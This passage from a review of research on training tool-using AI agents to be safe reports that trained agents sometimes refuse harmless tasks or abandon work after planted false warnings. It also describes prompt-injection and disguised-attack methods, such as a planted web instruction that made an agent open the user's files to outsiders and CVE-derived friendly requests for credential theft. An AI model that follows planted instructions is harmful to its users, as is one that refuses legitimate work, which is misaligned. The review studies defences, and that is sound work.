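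Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training data for situations like this in *SafeAgent*, using a method that their 2025 preprint called AutoSafe. They start with a set of tools and a type of damage, such as data loss, financial loss or a privacy leak. GPT-4o writes a user instruction that could lead to that damage. Some instructions are normal, some leave out important details, and some come from a malicious user. An agent then attempts the task while GPT-4o simulates the tools. In an adversarial mode, the simulator is given the risk that the task is meant to expose and makes up tool results that bring it about, for instance by putting private information in a file that the user wants to publish.

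After every step, a GPT-4o evaluator judges whether the proposed action is safe. At the first unsafe action, the program stores the instruction and the history up to that point, and the agent tries the step again. If the evaluator still judges the action unsafe, another model comments on the mistake and the agent revises its action, for up to ten rounds. The commenting model has to find the problem from the history, without a description of the hidden risk. The first action that passes becomes the target for supervised fine-tuning. Generating a scenario costs about ten cents and takes about a minute, and the published data contain just over 600 scenarios with their safe actions.

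The resulting targets are more varied than ToolSafety's refusals. Before moving files into another folder, a trained Llama-3.1-70B checked whether it would overwrite files with the same names. When a user wanted a baby's room set to 0 °C, it asked whether that temperature was safe. A trained Llama-3.1-8B refused to post instructions for a dangerous chemical reaction.

Zhou and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 50 scenarios from their own pipeline and 50 adapted from ToolEmu, a public set of simulated agent tasks. Across the eight comparisons, the share of safe actions rose by about 45 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B went from 12% to 62% on the first set and from 20% to 58% on the second. On 32 cases from real system interactions, the average gain was about 29 points. On types of damage left out of their training data, the models scored only two to four points below models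 trained on all types.

Risks that appear late in a task remained difficult for some models. The trained Llama-3.1-8B was safe in every case where the danger was present from the start, in 52% of cases where it emerged after one step, and in 33% where it emerged after more than three steps. GLM-4-9B showed no such decline. With only 50 scenarios in a test set, the groups with late risks must be small, so these percentages are rough.

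The same GPT-4o evaluator selected the training answers and graded the tests, so the models may have learned what this evaluator accepts as well as what is safe. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.63 between the humans themselves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores hardly changed when GPT-5-chat graded a subset of the tasks instead, so they are less likely to be the result of a quirk in GPT-4o's grading.

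The change in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Task completion rose in all eight comparisons, for example from 30% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B on the team's own scenarios. Safety training seldom makes a model more helpful, and the scoring may explain part of the rise. The generator specifies what the agent should achieve in each task, and in the task with the ambiguous notes, the agent should confirm with the user which ones to delete. An agent that stops to ask therefore scores for both safety and task completion. Zhou and colleagues report no test on tasks without a hidden risk, so it is unclear how often their agents stop unnecessarily.

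In three of the five examples in their printed logs, the trained model writes in its reasoning that it should check with the user, then ends the run with an empty final answer. If those logs are complete, the user never sees the question. The agent has avoided the damage, but to the user it seems to have abandoned the task without explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their training with ProGent, a safeguard outside the model that restricts which tool calls an agent may make. With ProGent alone, an untrained Llama agent acted safely in 88% of cases but completed only 24% of its tasks. With training alone, the agent acted safely in 62% of cases and completed 74% of its tasks. With both, the figures were 84% and 70%. A model that avoids most dangerous calls seems to run into ProGent's restrictions less often, so it can finish more of its tasks.

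### From software vulnerabilities to friendly requests

Most of ToolSafety's harmful requests are recognisable as harmful, but an attacker can disguise a request by leaving out alarming words. Radosevich and Halloran had found that Llama-3.3-70B refused requests containing words such as "hack" or "steal" but carried them out once those words were removed. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) called such requests falsely benign attacks and built a training set of them, MCP-FBAs.

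The "MCP" in MCP-FBAs stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to tools and data. Without a common standard, developers have to write separate code for each combination of application and tool. Under the protocol, a tool's provider runs a small program called a server, which lists the available tools, describes each one and specifies the inputs it needs. Any compatible application can read the list and let its model call the tools. Adopters include Google Cloud, Slack and Stripe.

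The protocol makes it easy to give one agent several sets of tools, and the combination can be more dangerous than each set alone. Halloran demonstrated this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet connected to a browser, a database and the user's files. The user asked the agent to save a web page in the database and later to search the database for a topic. Text planted on the page contained an instruction on that topic, and the agent followed it by changing the user's files in a way that would give an outsider access. In one of two demonstrations, the model had described the text as suspicious but still carried out the instruction after the user had given blanket permission for whatever the search returned.

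That demonstration is an indirect prompt injection, but the training set consists of requests from the user. Halloran started from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which had 291,161 entries in April 2025, each describing a known security flaw. Filtering for malicious code execution, remote access, credential theft and Linux left 34,391. GPT-4o translated each into a series of Linux commands, then judged whether an agent could achieve the same result with the protocol's standard file server, which has ten tools for tasks such as reading, writing, moving and searching files. It judged this possible for 1,150 attacks. For each one, GPT-4o worked out the sequence of tool calls and wrote a friendly request that would lead to it. One request asks the agent to take a quick look at a server program's logs, which might contain useful hints about credentials.

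Halloran inspected 100 random samples from the final collection but did not run the attacks, so an unknown number may not work. Some are also ambiguous. An administrator might have good reason to search their own server's logs, and the request alone does not show who is asking.

Of the 1,150 requests, 1,035 went into training and 115 into the test. The data also includes harmless requests, with 1,035 for training and 171 for testing. Claude wrote the harmless requests in roles such as a student or a business executive who needs a particular file tool, and Halloran checked them by hand.

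Halloran trained the models with DPO, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For an attack, the preferred answer was always the same refusal, and the rejected answer was the tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred answer used the right tool and the rejected answer used its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it. This produced 4,410 pairs, a little over two for each training request.

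### Strict, majority and mean refusal

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. When Xie and colleagues counted a task as refused only if their Llama model refused it in all 16 attempts, its refusal rate on AgentHarm fell from 76.1% to 67.6%. Halloran's main test collected ten answers to every request and counted refusals in three ways.

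Let $n$ be the number of attack requests and $c_i$ the number of refusals among the ten answers to request $i$. Then

$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i = 10], \qquad \text{majority} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i > 5], \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{10}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Strict refusal counts a request only if the model refused it all ten times, and majority refusal counts it if the model refused more than half the time. Mean refusal is the share of all answers that were refusals.

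Suppose a model is given four requests ten times each and refuses them 10, 9, 6 and 1 times. Its strict refusal rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. Its majority rate is 3 in 4, or 75%, and its mean rate is 26 in 40, or 65%. An attacker with ten tries at each request would get past this model on three of the four requests, which only the strict rate shows.

The gap was just as wide in Halloran's experiments, where the best configuration had a majority rate of 99.1%, a mean rate of 97% and a strict rate of 79.8%. If each of the ten answers had an independent 97% chance of being a refusal, the strict rate would be $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. The actual rate is a little higher because the failures cluster on certain requests. Strict rates depend on the number of attempts, so a rate over ten answers is not comparable with one over five or sixteen.

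Halloran used two other language models to judge whether the model's written reply was a refusal, but did not measure whether the model made the harmful calls. The experiments on chat refusals showed that a model can decline in writing and still make the call. The measure can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a friendly but useless reply counts as a failure to refuse even though it does no damage.

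### What DPO achieved

The test covered eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest strict refusal rate, at 23.8%. DPO raised its rate to 34%, the best result of any DPO-trained model, so it still failed at least once in ten attempts on two-thirds of the attacks. The two DeepSeek-R1 imitators hardly improved. Extending the larger one's training from 15 to 90 passes through the data only about doubled its strict refusal rate, which had started below 2%. Halloran tried nine variants of the DPO loss on Llama-3.2-1B, and none beat the standard version's 23.9%.

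The training pairs may explain part of this weakness. In the two examples that Halloran prints, one DPO-trained model offered to help and asked about the user's directories, and the other began planning how to explain the available tools. The pairs contain no answers of this kind, only the fixed refusal and the harmful tool calls. DPO can reduce its loss by making the written tool calls less probable, which need not affect an offer of help that the model would have given anyway. The loss leveled off early while the refusal rate stayed low, which fits this explanation. Testing it would require rejected answers sampled from the models themselves, which Halloran did not try.

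Halloran gives the average strict refusal rate as 8.5% before training and 6.7% after DPO, a decline, but also reports an average improvement of 87%. The 6.7% figure cannot be an ordinary average over the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B at 34% and Llama-3.2-1B at 23.9% would alone bring the average to 7.2%, even if the other six models had rates of 0%.

The 87% is probably an average of each model's relative improvement, which gives great weight to models that start near zero. If one model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 3% and another's stayed at 24%, the average relative improvement would be 100%, but the average refusal rate would rise only from 12.5% to 13.5%. In Halloran's data, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.8% to 34%, a relative improvement of 43%, so other models must have had much larger relative improvements, probably from very low rates.

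The paper puts the average at 12.2% when models receive retrieved examples at run time, and at 24.1% when they also have DPO. The 12.2% figure also looks too low for an ordinary average. With retrieved examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.4% and the larger DeepSeek-R1 imitator 19.3%, which would leave less than five points for the other six models together. All four averages could be correct if 6.7%, 12.2% and 24.1% are medians or geometric means and 8.5% is an ordinary average, though the paper does not say so. The first three could then be compared with one another but not with the 8.5%. The results for individual models are more reliable, and they show that DPO helped some models moderately and others hardly at all.

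### Retrieved examples instead of training

Halloran's alternative, RAG-Pref, leaves the model unchanged. When a request arrives, a program searches the training set for the harmless examples and the attacks that most resemble the request. It adds both to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the harmless examples and avoid the attacks. The method adapts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

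Retrieving examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate from 23.8% to 73.4% without any training, and to 79.8% when combined with DPO. The larger DeepSeek-R1 imitator's rate rose from below 2% to 19.3%, and to 24.8% with both. The smallest models gained more from DPO than from the examples. The combination adds no new information, since the retrieved examples come from the same data as the DPO pairs. Halloran suggests that the examples remind the model of what it learned in training.

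Xie and colleagues had much less success with examples in the prompt. They gave their baseline models a few fixed demonstrations of safe behaviour, and Llama's refusals on AgentHarm rose only from 10.8% to 28.4%. Qwen's refusals of harmful requests on ToolSword even fell, from 76.4% to 52.7%. Halloran instead retrieves different examples for each request and includes attacks to avoid. The test attacks come from the same catalogue and the same GPT-4o prompts as the stored examples, so the search should usually find a similar one. A real defender might not have this advantage, because an attack written in another style or for other tools might not resemble any stored example.

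*Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (Halloran, May 2026) tested five of the models on the same attacks again and added SafeDPO. This variant of DPO also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and it adds a corresponding offset to the loss. The table shows mean refusal rates.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | SafeDPO | Retrieved examples | SafeDPO and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
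| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% | 64% |

SafeDPO raises refusal only slightly more than DPO does. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate is 22% without training, 30% with DPO, 33% with SafeDPO and 62% with retrieved examples alone. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, where SafeDPO and retrieved examples together reach 88%, far more than either achieves separately. Retrieval also takes much less time to set up. For the 14-billion-parameter model, preparing the database took about six seconds, while DPO took 13.3 hours. Retrieval made the prompts longer, so answering the test requests took 1.8 hours instead of 1.4.

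These rates are much higher than those of 2025, mainly because the follow-up reports mean refusal instead of strict refusal. For the 14-billion-parameter model with retrieved examples, the 64% in the table corresponds to a strict rate of 19.3% in the first paper. Halloran warned in that paper that mean and majority rates "drastically oversell security". The follow-up gives no strict rates, so it cannot show whether SafeDPO makes refusals more consistent from one attempt to the next.

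### Whether harmless requests still get through

The 2025 paper reports that adding retrieved examples of attacks to the prompt did not make models overly suspicious. All models accepted nearly all of the 171 harmless test requests in all ten attempts, before and after DPO and with or without the examples.

This result is almost uninformative because of how Halloran chose the judge. One criterion was that the judge should count every answer to the harmless test requests as an acceptance. Several existing judges failed because they labelled some of those answers as refusals, which Halloran treated as errors. Another model also rechecks the final judge's verdicts, but only when the judge finds that a model refused a harmless request or accepted an attack, so the recheck can only improve the reported results. Some of the corrections were surely right, but a judge selected in this way can't provide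 independent evidence that over-refusal is rare.

The harmless requests are also easy to tell from the attacks because they are everyday uses of file tools. The set has no deliberate near misses, such as a request from an administrator who needs to check which accounts have access to a machine. AgentHarm's matched pairs of harmful and harmless tasks are a harder test.

The effect of SafeDPO on harmless tool requests is still unknown, because Halloran's follow-up paper reports no results on them. The paper measures helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two tests of conversation. Retrieved examples improved the scores on both, but the examples used in those tests came from a collection of ordinary chat preferences and contained no file-tool attacks. The paper also leaves for future work attackers who know which examples the defender has stored and word their requests so that the search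 finds nothing similar.

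## MOSAIC: refusal as an action the model can choose

Refusals written as text are awkward to count and to train. Halloran needed two language models to decide whether a reply was a refusal, and Nawal and colleagues point out that even a clear refusal doesn't prove that the model withheld the tool call. An alternative is to make refusal a tool. The model then declines a task by calling that tool, just as it would call another to send an email, and ordinary software can detect which one it called.

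*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes MOSAIC, a training method built around this idea at Microsoft Research. MOSAIC also doesn't need written example answers. The agent attempts each task several times, and a second language model compares the attempts.

### Plan, check, then act or refuse

At every turn, a MOSAIC agent first writes a plan. It may then write a safety check, a separately marked block in which it considers how much harm the next action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the last tool result revealed a new risk. The model starts the check by writing the block's opening marker; no outside program triggers it. The turn ends with a tool call, a final answer, or a call to the refusal tool that includes a reason. An answer or a refusal ends the run.

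In the mailbox example, opening a meeting request probably needs no check. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague's medical details around the office, the agent should plan, check and call the refusal tool, which ends the run before any email is sent.

A trainer can reward a refusal call directly because its fixed form makes it easy to recognise. The model chooses between this call and the other tool calls, so making refusal more probable at that point in the turn makes the others less probable. Refusing also ends the run, which prevents any later forbidden call. But it can't reverse calls the agent has already made, so the reward has to distinguish an early refusal from a late one.

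### Comparing attempts in pairs

Suppose the assistant makes four attempts at the request about the medical details, and all four end in a refusal. Attempt A refuses at once. Attempts B and C open the colleague's medical file first, and D gets as far as putting the details into a draft. None of them sends anything. A judge that scores each attempt separately might well label all four acceptable, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal rewards.

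Agarwal and colleagues show the judge, GPT-4o, two complete attempts at a time and ask which is better or whether they are equally good. Four attempts make six pairs. With $P(\tau_i,\tau_j)$ equal to 1 if the judge prefers attempt $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the reward is

$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j\neq i} P(\tau_i,\tau_j) \;+\; r_{\text{format}} \;-\; \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\Big).$$

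The sum ranges from 0 to 3. The format term ranges from 0 to 2 and rewards output that the surrounding program can parse. The last term penalises long turns, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the turn. A turn of 600 tokens loses half a point, and one of 1,200 tokens loses 2 points, equal to the reward for winning two comparisons.

If A beats the other three, B and C tie, and both beat D, the scores are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. If format and length are the same for all four, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.06, which gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the immediate refusal (A) more probable and the drafting (D) less probable, and leaves the probabilities of B and C roughly unchanged.

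Dividing by the standard deviation can make one close verdict count as much as a clean sweep. If the judge had called five of the six pairs ties and preferred A only to D, the scores would be 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the advantages would again be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This matters because the judge has a measurable position bias. In one training run it favoured the attempt shown first about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. The team shuffles the order, so the bias favours no attempt on average, but it still adds noise. Ties also rose from about half of all comparisons to three quarters during training, so later groups depended on fewer decided pairs.

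Under the judge's instructions, the agent should refuse a harmful task straight away, and trying to complete it in some safe way counts as wrong. The agent should not refuse a harmless task, and in doubtful cases the judge should prefer completion. The judge doesn't always follow these instructions. In the group of attempts that Agarwal and colleagues print to show that some excess caution remains, the user makes a harmless request for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file scored 2.5, two answers from memory scored 1 and 0.5, and a refusal scored 2. By the same arithmetic, the refusal's advantage is about +0.63, so on this task training made refusing a harmless request more likely.

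The rule against safe completion also doesn't account for requests that are only partly acceptable, such as one to answer the meeting requests and circulate the medical details. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) raise this objection to refusal training in general. They argue that an agent should usually do the task within the authority the user has granted, and that refusal fits only the extreme case where the user has granted none. They conclude that checks outside the model should enforce permissions, because the model never sees what the user granted. This is too strong as a general claim, since a developer can state permissions in the system message and an agent can ask about them. But their point about scope applies to MOSAIC's judge, which has no instruction to reward an agent for doing only the acceptable part of a request.

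### What training changed

The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. Agarwal and colleagues then tested four open-weight models on other benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. In Agent Security Bench, which is unrelated to Agent-SafetyBench, malicious instructions appear in the user's message (direct) or in a tool result (indirect). The harm score is the average AgentHarm checklist score on harmful tasks, so lower is safer.

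| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% | 34% → 39% |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% | 31% → 26% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% | 30% → 18% |
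| Harmless tasks completed (Agent Security Bench) | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B's harm score halved, mainly because the model refused more often. On the harmful tasks it still accepted, the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Its performance on ordinary tasks didn't drop much, and its accuracy on a multi-turn test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 21% to 28.5%.

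The largest change in the table, Qwen3-4B's rise from 44% to 85% of harmless tasks completed, probably has little to do with safety. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the model wrote 1,172 tokens per turn before training and 262 afterwards. The length penalty takes about 1.9 points off a turn of the original length, nearly as much as winning two comparisons earns, so training strongly favored less deliberation. Qwen3-4B used the safety check in only 0.1% of its turns, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 30% for Phi-4. Agarwal and colleagues never trained without the length penalty, so we don't know how much of the change it caused.

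Before training, Phi-4 refused harmless tasks more often than the other three models. Training cut this refusal rate by 56%, from 43% to 19%, but both kinds of injection then succeeded more often and the model refused fewer harmful tasks. Its results on PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak personal information while using tools, were also mixed. Leakage fell from 38% to 32% of runs, but the model became less helpful, and leakage among its helpful answers barely changed (42% to 41%). Qwen2.5-7B did better on PrivacyLens, with leakage among its helpful answers falling from 48% to 37% and its helpfulness rising slightly.

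Most of these figures come from one training run per model. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings, and the results varied widely. Harm scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, all better than the untrained model's 0.18. Indirect injections succeeded between 25% and 43% of the time, and the worst run was slightly more vulnerable than the untrained model. Refusals of harmless tasks ranged from 8% to 31%. The run with the lowest harm score also refused harmless tasks most often, so a developer who trains once and measures only harm could easily end up with a model that refuses too much.

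The reruns also help interpret the ablations, in which the team removed one part of the method at a time. The safety check mostly makes the model more willing to refuse. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well below the lowest rerun's 75%, so that effect is real. But its harm score rose only to 0.12, and indirect injections succeeded less often than in the main run (24% against 33%).

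The evidence for pairwise comparison is weaker. When the judge instead labelled each attempt appropriate or inappropriate, refusal of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, which is within the range of the reruns. Indirect injections succeeded 44% of the time, just above the worst rerun. A two-way label is also the coarsest alternative to pairwise comparison. The team didn't try a judge that scored each attempt out of ten, which could separate an early refusal from a late one without any pairs.

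Comparing whole runs also doesn't identify which step made one of them safer. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, tested DPO on pairs of complete safe and unsafe runs and found that the trained models stayed close to the untrained baseline. It attributes this to the preference being spread over two different histories instead of focused on the decisive step. Unlike DPO, MOSAIC samples new attempts from the current model throughout training, and its models did change. Still, this problem may account for some of the variation between runs.

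### The prompt and the tool without any training

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't train GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they gave the models only the MOSAIC prompt and the refusal tool. Refusals of AgentHarm's harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 91% for GPT-5. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 24% for GPT-5.

The baseline agents' zero refusal counts look like an artefact, probably because the count includes only calls to the refusal tool, which those agents did not have. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that GPT-4o refused about half of the same benchmark's harmful tasks without such a tool. GPT-5 without the tool also scored 0.68 on harmless tasks but only 0.11 on harmful ones, which is hard to explain if it was trying equally hard at both. The harm scores are a better guide. They fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o, but only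 from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. Scores on harmless tasks also fell. If a refused task counts as zero, GPT-5's average dropped from 0.68 to about 0.55, and GPT-4o's from 0.80 to about 0.61.

The open-weight models seem to have had the prompt from the start, since even the untrained versions wrote safety checks. Their rows in the table therefore show what training adds to the prompt, while the GPT figures show the effect of the prompt and the tool without training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* says in its lay summary that small open models trained this way matched far larger commercial ones. That holds for harm scores and for refusals of harmful tasks when both have the prompt and the tool. It doesn't hold for indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5 and between 18% and 43% of the time against the trained open models.

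### Fixed rules in place of a judge

A year before ICML 2026, Sha, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group had already used reinforcement learning to train agents against malicious users and malicious tools together. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts both user requests and tools into benign, malicious and sensitive. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive ones, such as deleting a directory. If a tool returns a planted instruction, the agent should tell the user and wait. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model generated 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs for training, and a simulated environment executed the tool calls.

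Because every example has a label, fixed rules can compute the reward, and no judge has to compare attempts. The reward is a product of conditions that each equal 1 or 0, so one failure cancels everything:

- For a benign request, the agent must make at least one well-formed tool call and must not ask for confirmation.
- For a malicious request, it must make no tool call, and a classifier must recognise its reply as a refusal.
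- For a sensitive request or a malicious tool result, it must ask first. The environment answers yes or no at random, and the agent must act accordingly.

All of this applies only if the output ends properly and closes its reasoning block. The team added the refusal classifier after finding that penalizing tool calls alone taught the model to attempt them without the usual markers. A dedicated refusal tool would have made the classifier unnecessary, although the model might still have tried making tool calls without the markers.

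The rule for benign requests is weak because it checks that a call has a name and arguments, but not that the agent chose the right tool or finished the job. The results suggest that this weakness matters. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training on users only, and after training on users and tools.

| Test | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users, own test (higher is safer) | 0.9 → 99.2 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 97.3 → 99.2 |
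| Risky requests, public test (higher is safer) | 15.3 → 69.9 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 88.8 → 43.5 |
| Malicious tools, own test (higher is safer) | 0 → 44.8 → 92.5 | 0 → 10.9 → 94.6 |
| Malicious tools, InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 → 26.7 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 51.4 → 3.0 |
| Ordinary tasks, own test | 56.0 → 97.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 92.5 → 94.6 |
| Ordinary tasks, Berkeley leaderboard | 95.3 → 84.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 68.5 → 67.3 |
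| Ordinary tasks, Berkeley leaderboard, Live part | 75.2 → 54.7 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 32.2 → 42.2 |

Joint training looks almost perfect on the team's own tests. The abstract reports strong utility on benign tasks, but the 14-billion-parameter model lost 28 points on one part of the public leaderboard and 33 on the other. The team's own tests resemble the training data, partly because the same DeepSeek model wrote many of them, so the public scores are better evidence of how the model handles new situations.

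Adding malicious tools to the training also made both models worse on the public test of risky requests, where the larger model's score fell from 88.8 to 43.5. Sha and colleagues don't explain the drop. They call this test Agent SafetyBench but cite the paper behind Agent Security Bench, so the scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. A safety prompt with no training had a harsher effect on the larger model, cutting its InjecAgent score to 0.1 and its score on the team's own ordinary tasks to 4.3.

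Later work suggests that the rules themselves need not reduce performance so much. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied a slightly adapted version of the reward to Qwen3-8B. The model's AgentHarm harm score fell from 52.9% to 0, while its Berkeley leaderboard score fell only from 83.7% to 80.8%. But with the same reward, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0 on the leaderboard in all three training attempts because it repeated itself or stopped issuing calls.

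Where MOSAIC asks a judge which of two attempts is better, Loye and colleagues have GPT-5.1 write a checklist for each task, covering the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the reply and the help given. Ordinary code checks every item except whether a reply is a refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% under the fixed rules, and the leaderboard score was 79.5%. On Qwen3-14B, the checklists did only slightly better than the rules, with a failure rate of 24.8% against 26.4%. Training did not collapse on GLM-4.7-Flash, but safety improved less.

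The two harm scores of 0 on AgentHarm are weak evidence of good judgement. The training set held 2,000 harmful tasks and only 118 benign ones, and the team reports no results on AgentHarm's harmless half, which would show whether the model refuses anything suspicious. None of these papers compares checklists with pairwise judging on the same model and data.

### Stopping an agent with a false warning

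As the mailbox example showed, if an agent refuses readily, anyone who can plant text where it will read it can stop its work. In a hospital or a payments office, that interruption alone can be harmful.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured this with 51 legitimate tasks, each in a clean version and in one where a document or note also contained a fabricated warning, although the official records in the simulated environment showed no problem. The attack counted as successful if the agent finished the clean task but not the one with the warning. Adding an instruction to put caution first to the ordinary prompt raised the attack's success rate from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts, so a test without an attacker would not have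 revealed the problem. GPT-5.4's clean completion fell from 88% to 71%, so some of its failures had other causes.

Agents seem to stop partly because of alarming language. In seven document tasks that restricted what the agents could do, DeepSeek always stopped when the text used explicit warnings and never stopped when it stated the same restriction as plain facts. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the pattern did not reappear in a second environment for publishing documents.

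Xiao proposes having the agent check a warning against authoritative records before obeying it. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised completion from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging trust labels on the warnings made little difference there, because the agents could still consult the records. In the publishing environment, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The experiment also labeled which sources to trust, and a real system would need a way to establish those labels.

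These experiments used prompts, so they don't show that training a model to refuse has the same effect. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) suggests that training is at most part of the cause. In that study, false safety alerts of a few words, spoken where a robot could hear them, made it stop, even when its model had no safety alignment. Filtering out such words would also block real emergency warnings.

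MOSAIC's figures on indirect injection suggest a similar problem. Without the prompt and the refusal tool, GPT-5 followed the planted instruction in 3% of attacked runs. With them, it followed the instruction in 2% but called the refusal tool in 65%, which ends the user's task, so it can have finished the task in at most a third of the runs. The trained Qwen2.5-7B followed the injection in 33% of runs and refused in 61%, leaving 6% in which it could have finished the task. The version trained without a safety check followed it in 24% and refused in 28%, leaving 48%. Agarwal and colleagues count more refusals under injection as an improvement and don't report how often the user's task succeeded in these runs. The version without the check may have been the better agent if the goal is to ignore the planted text and finish the task.

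A trainer can instead exclude refusal as a response to an attack on a legitimate task. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) has a model propose corrected versions of its failed runs, replays them in the environment, and discards those that merely refuse a legitimate task. The model then trains on the best of the rest. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B's task success under attack rose from 13% to 39%, though the planted instructions still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 81%. On AgentHarm, the share of harmful user requests it carried out fell from 72% to 12.5%.

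## SecAlign and the test that found broken agents

Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and later also at Meta, trained models to ignore planted instructions and finish the user's job. They did this in three successive projects, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. In March 2026 Shawn Li and Yue Zhao reported that this kind of training had left small models unable to carry out ordinary agent tasks. Chen's group had also found serious damage, and had largely repaired it. But much of the evidence that such training generally makes models less capable does not measure what it appears to.

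### Two channels instead of one

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from database security. Injection attacks on databases worked because programs sent commands and data in a single string, and the fix was to send them separately. StruQ, short for "structured queries", does the same for a language model. A small program puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, so an attacker can't use them to close the data section and open a new instruction.

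The model still has to learn what the sections mean. Chen and colleagues used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data section, if there was one. Half of these additions began with a fake answer, as if the first task were already finished. They always trained the model to answer the original instruction.

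Training cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from as high as 96% to at most 2% on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. Optimised attacks still got through. GCG, a gradient search that needs the model's weights, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

The team also tried training the model to respond to fake markers with a short rejection. That model began rejecting clean requests and gained no protection against most attacks, so the final recipe contains no refusals.

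### A preference pair without a refusal

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer but does not directly lower the probability of the attacker's answer. In an image classifier with a few classes, raising one nearly always lowers the other, but a language model has so many possible outputs that the attacker's answer can remain likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses DPO, which trains on both answers at once.

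In one SecAlign training pair, the developer tells the model to write a Python function for the task in the data section. That section contains a question about how to determine whether a number is prime, followed by one about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is a function that tests for primes, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers are harmless and neither is a refusal, so the pair teaches the model whose question to answer. Pairs like this need no human labelling, because the second question and its answer come from another Alpaca example.

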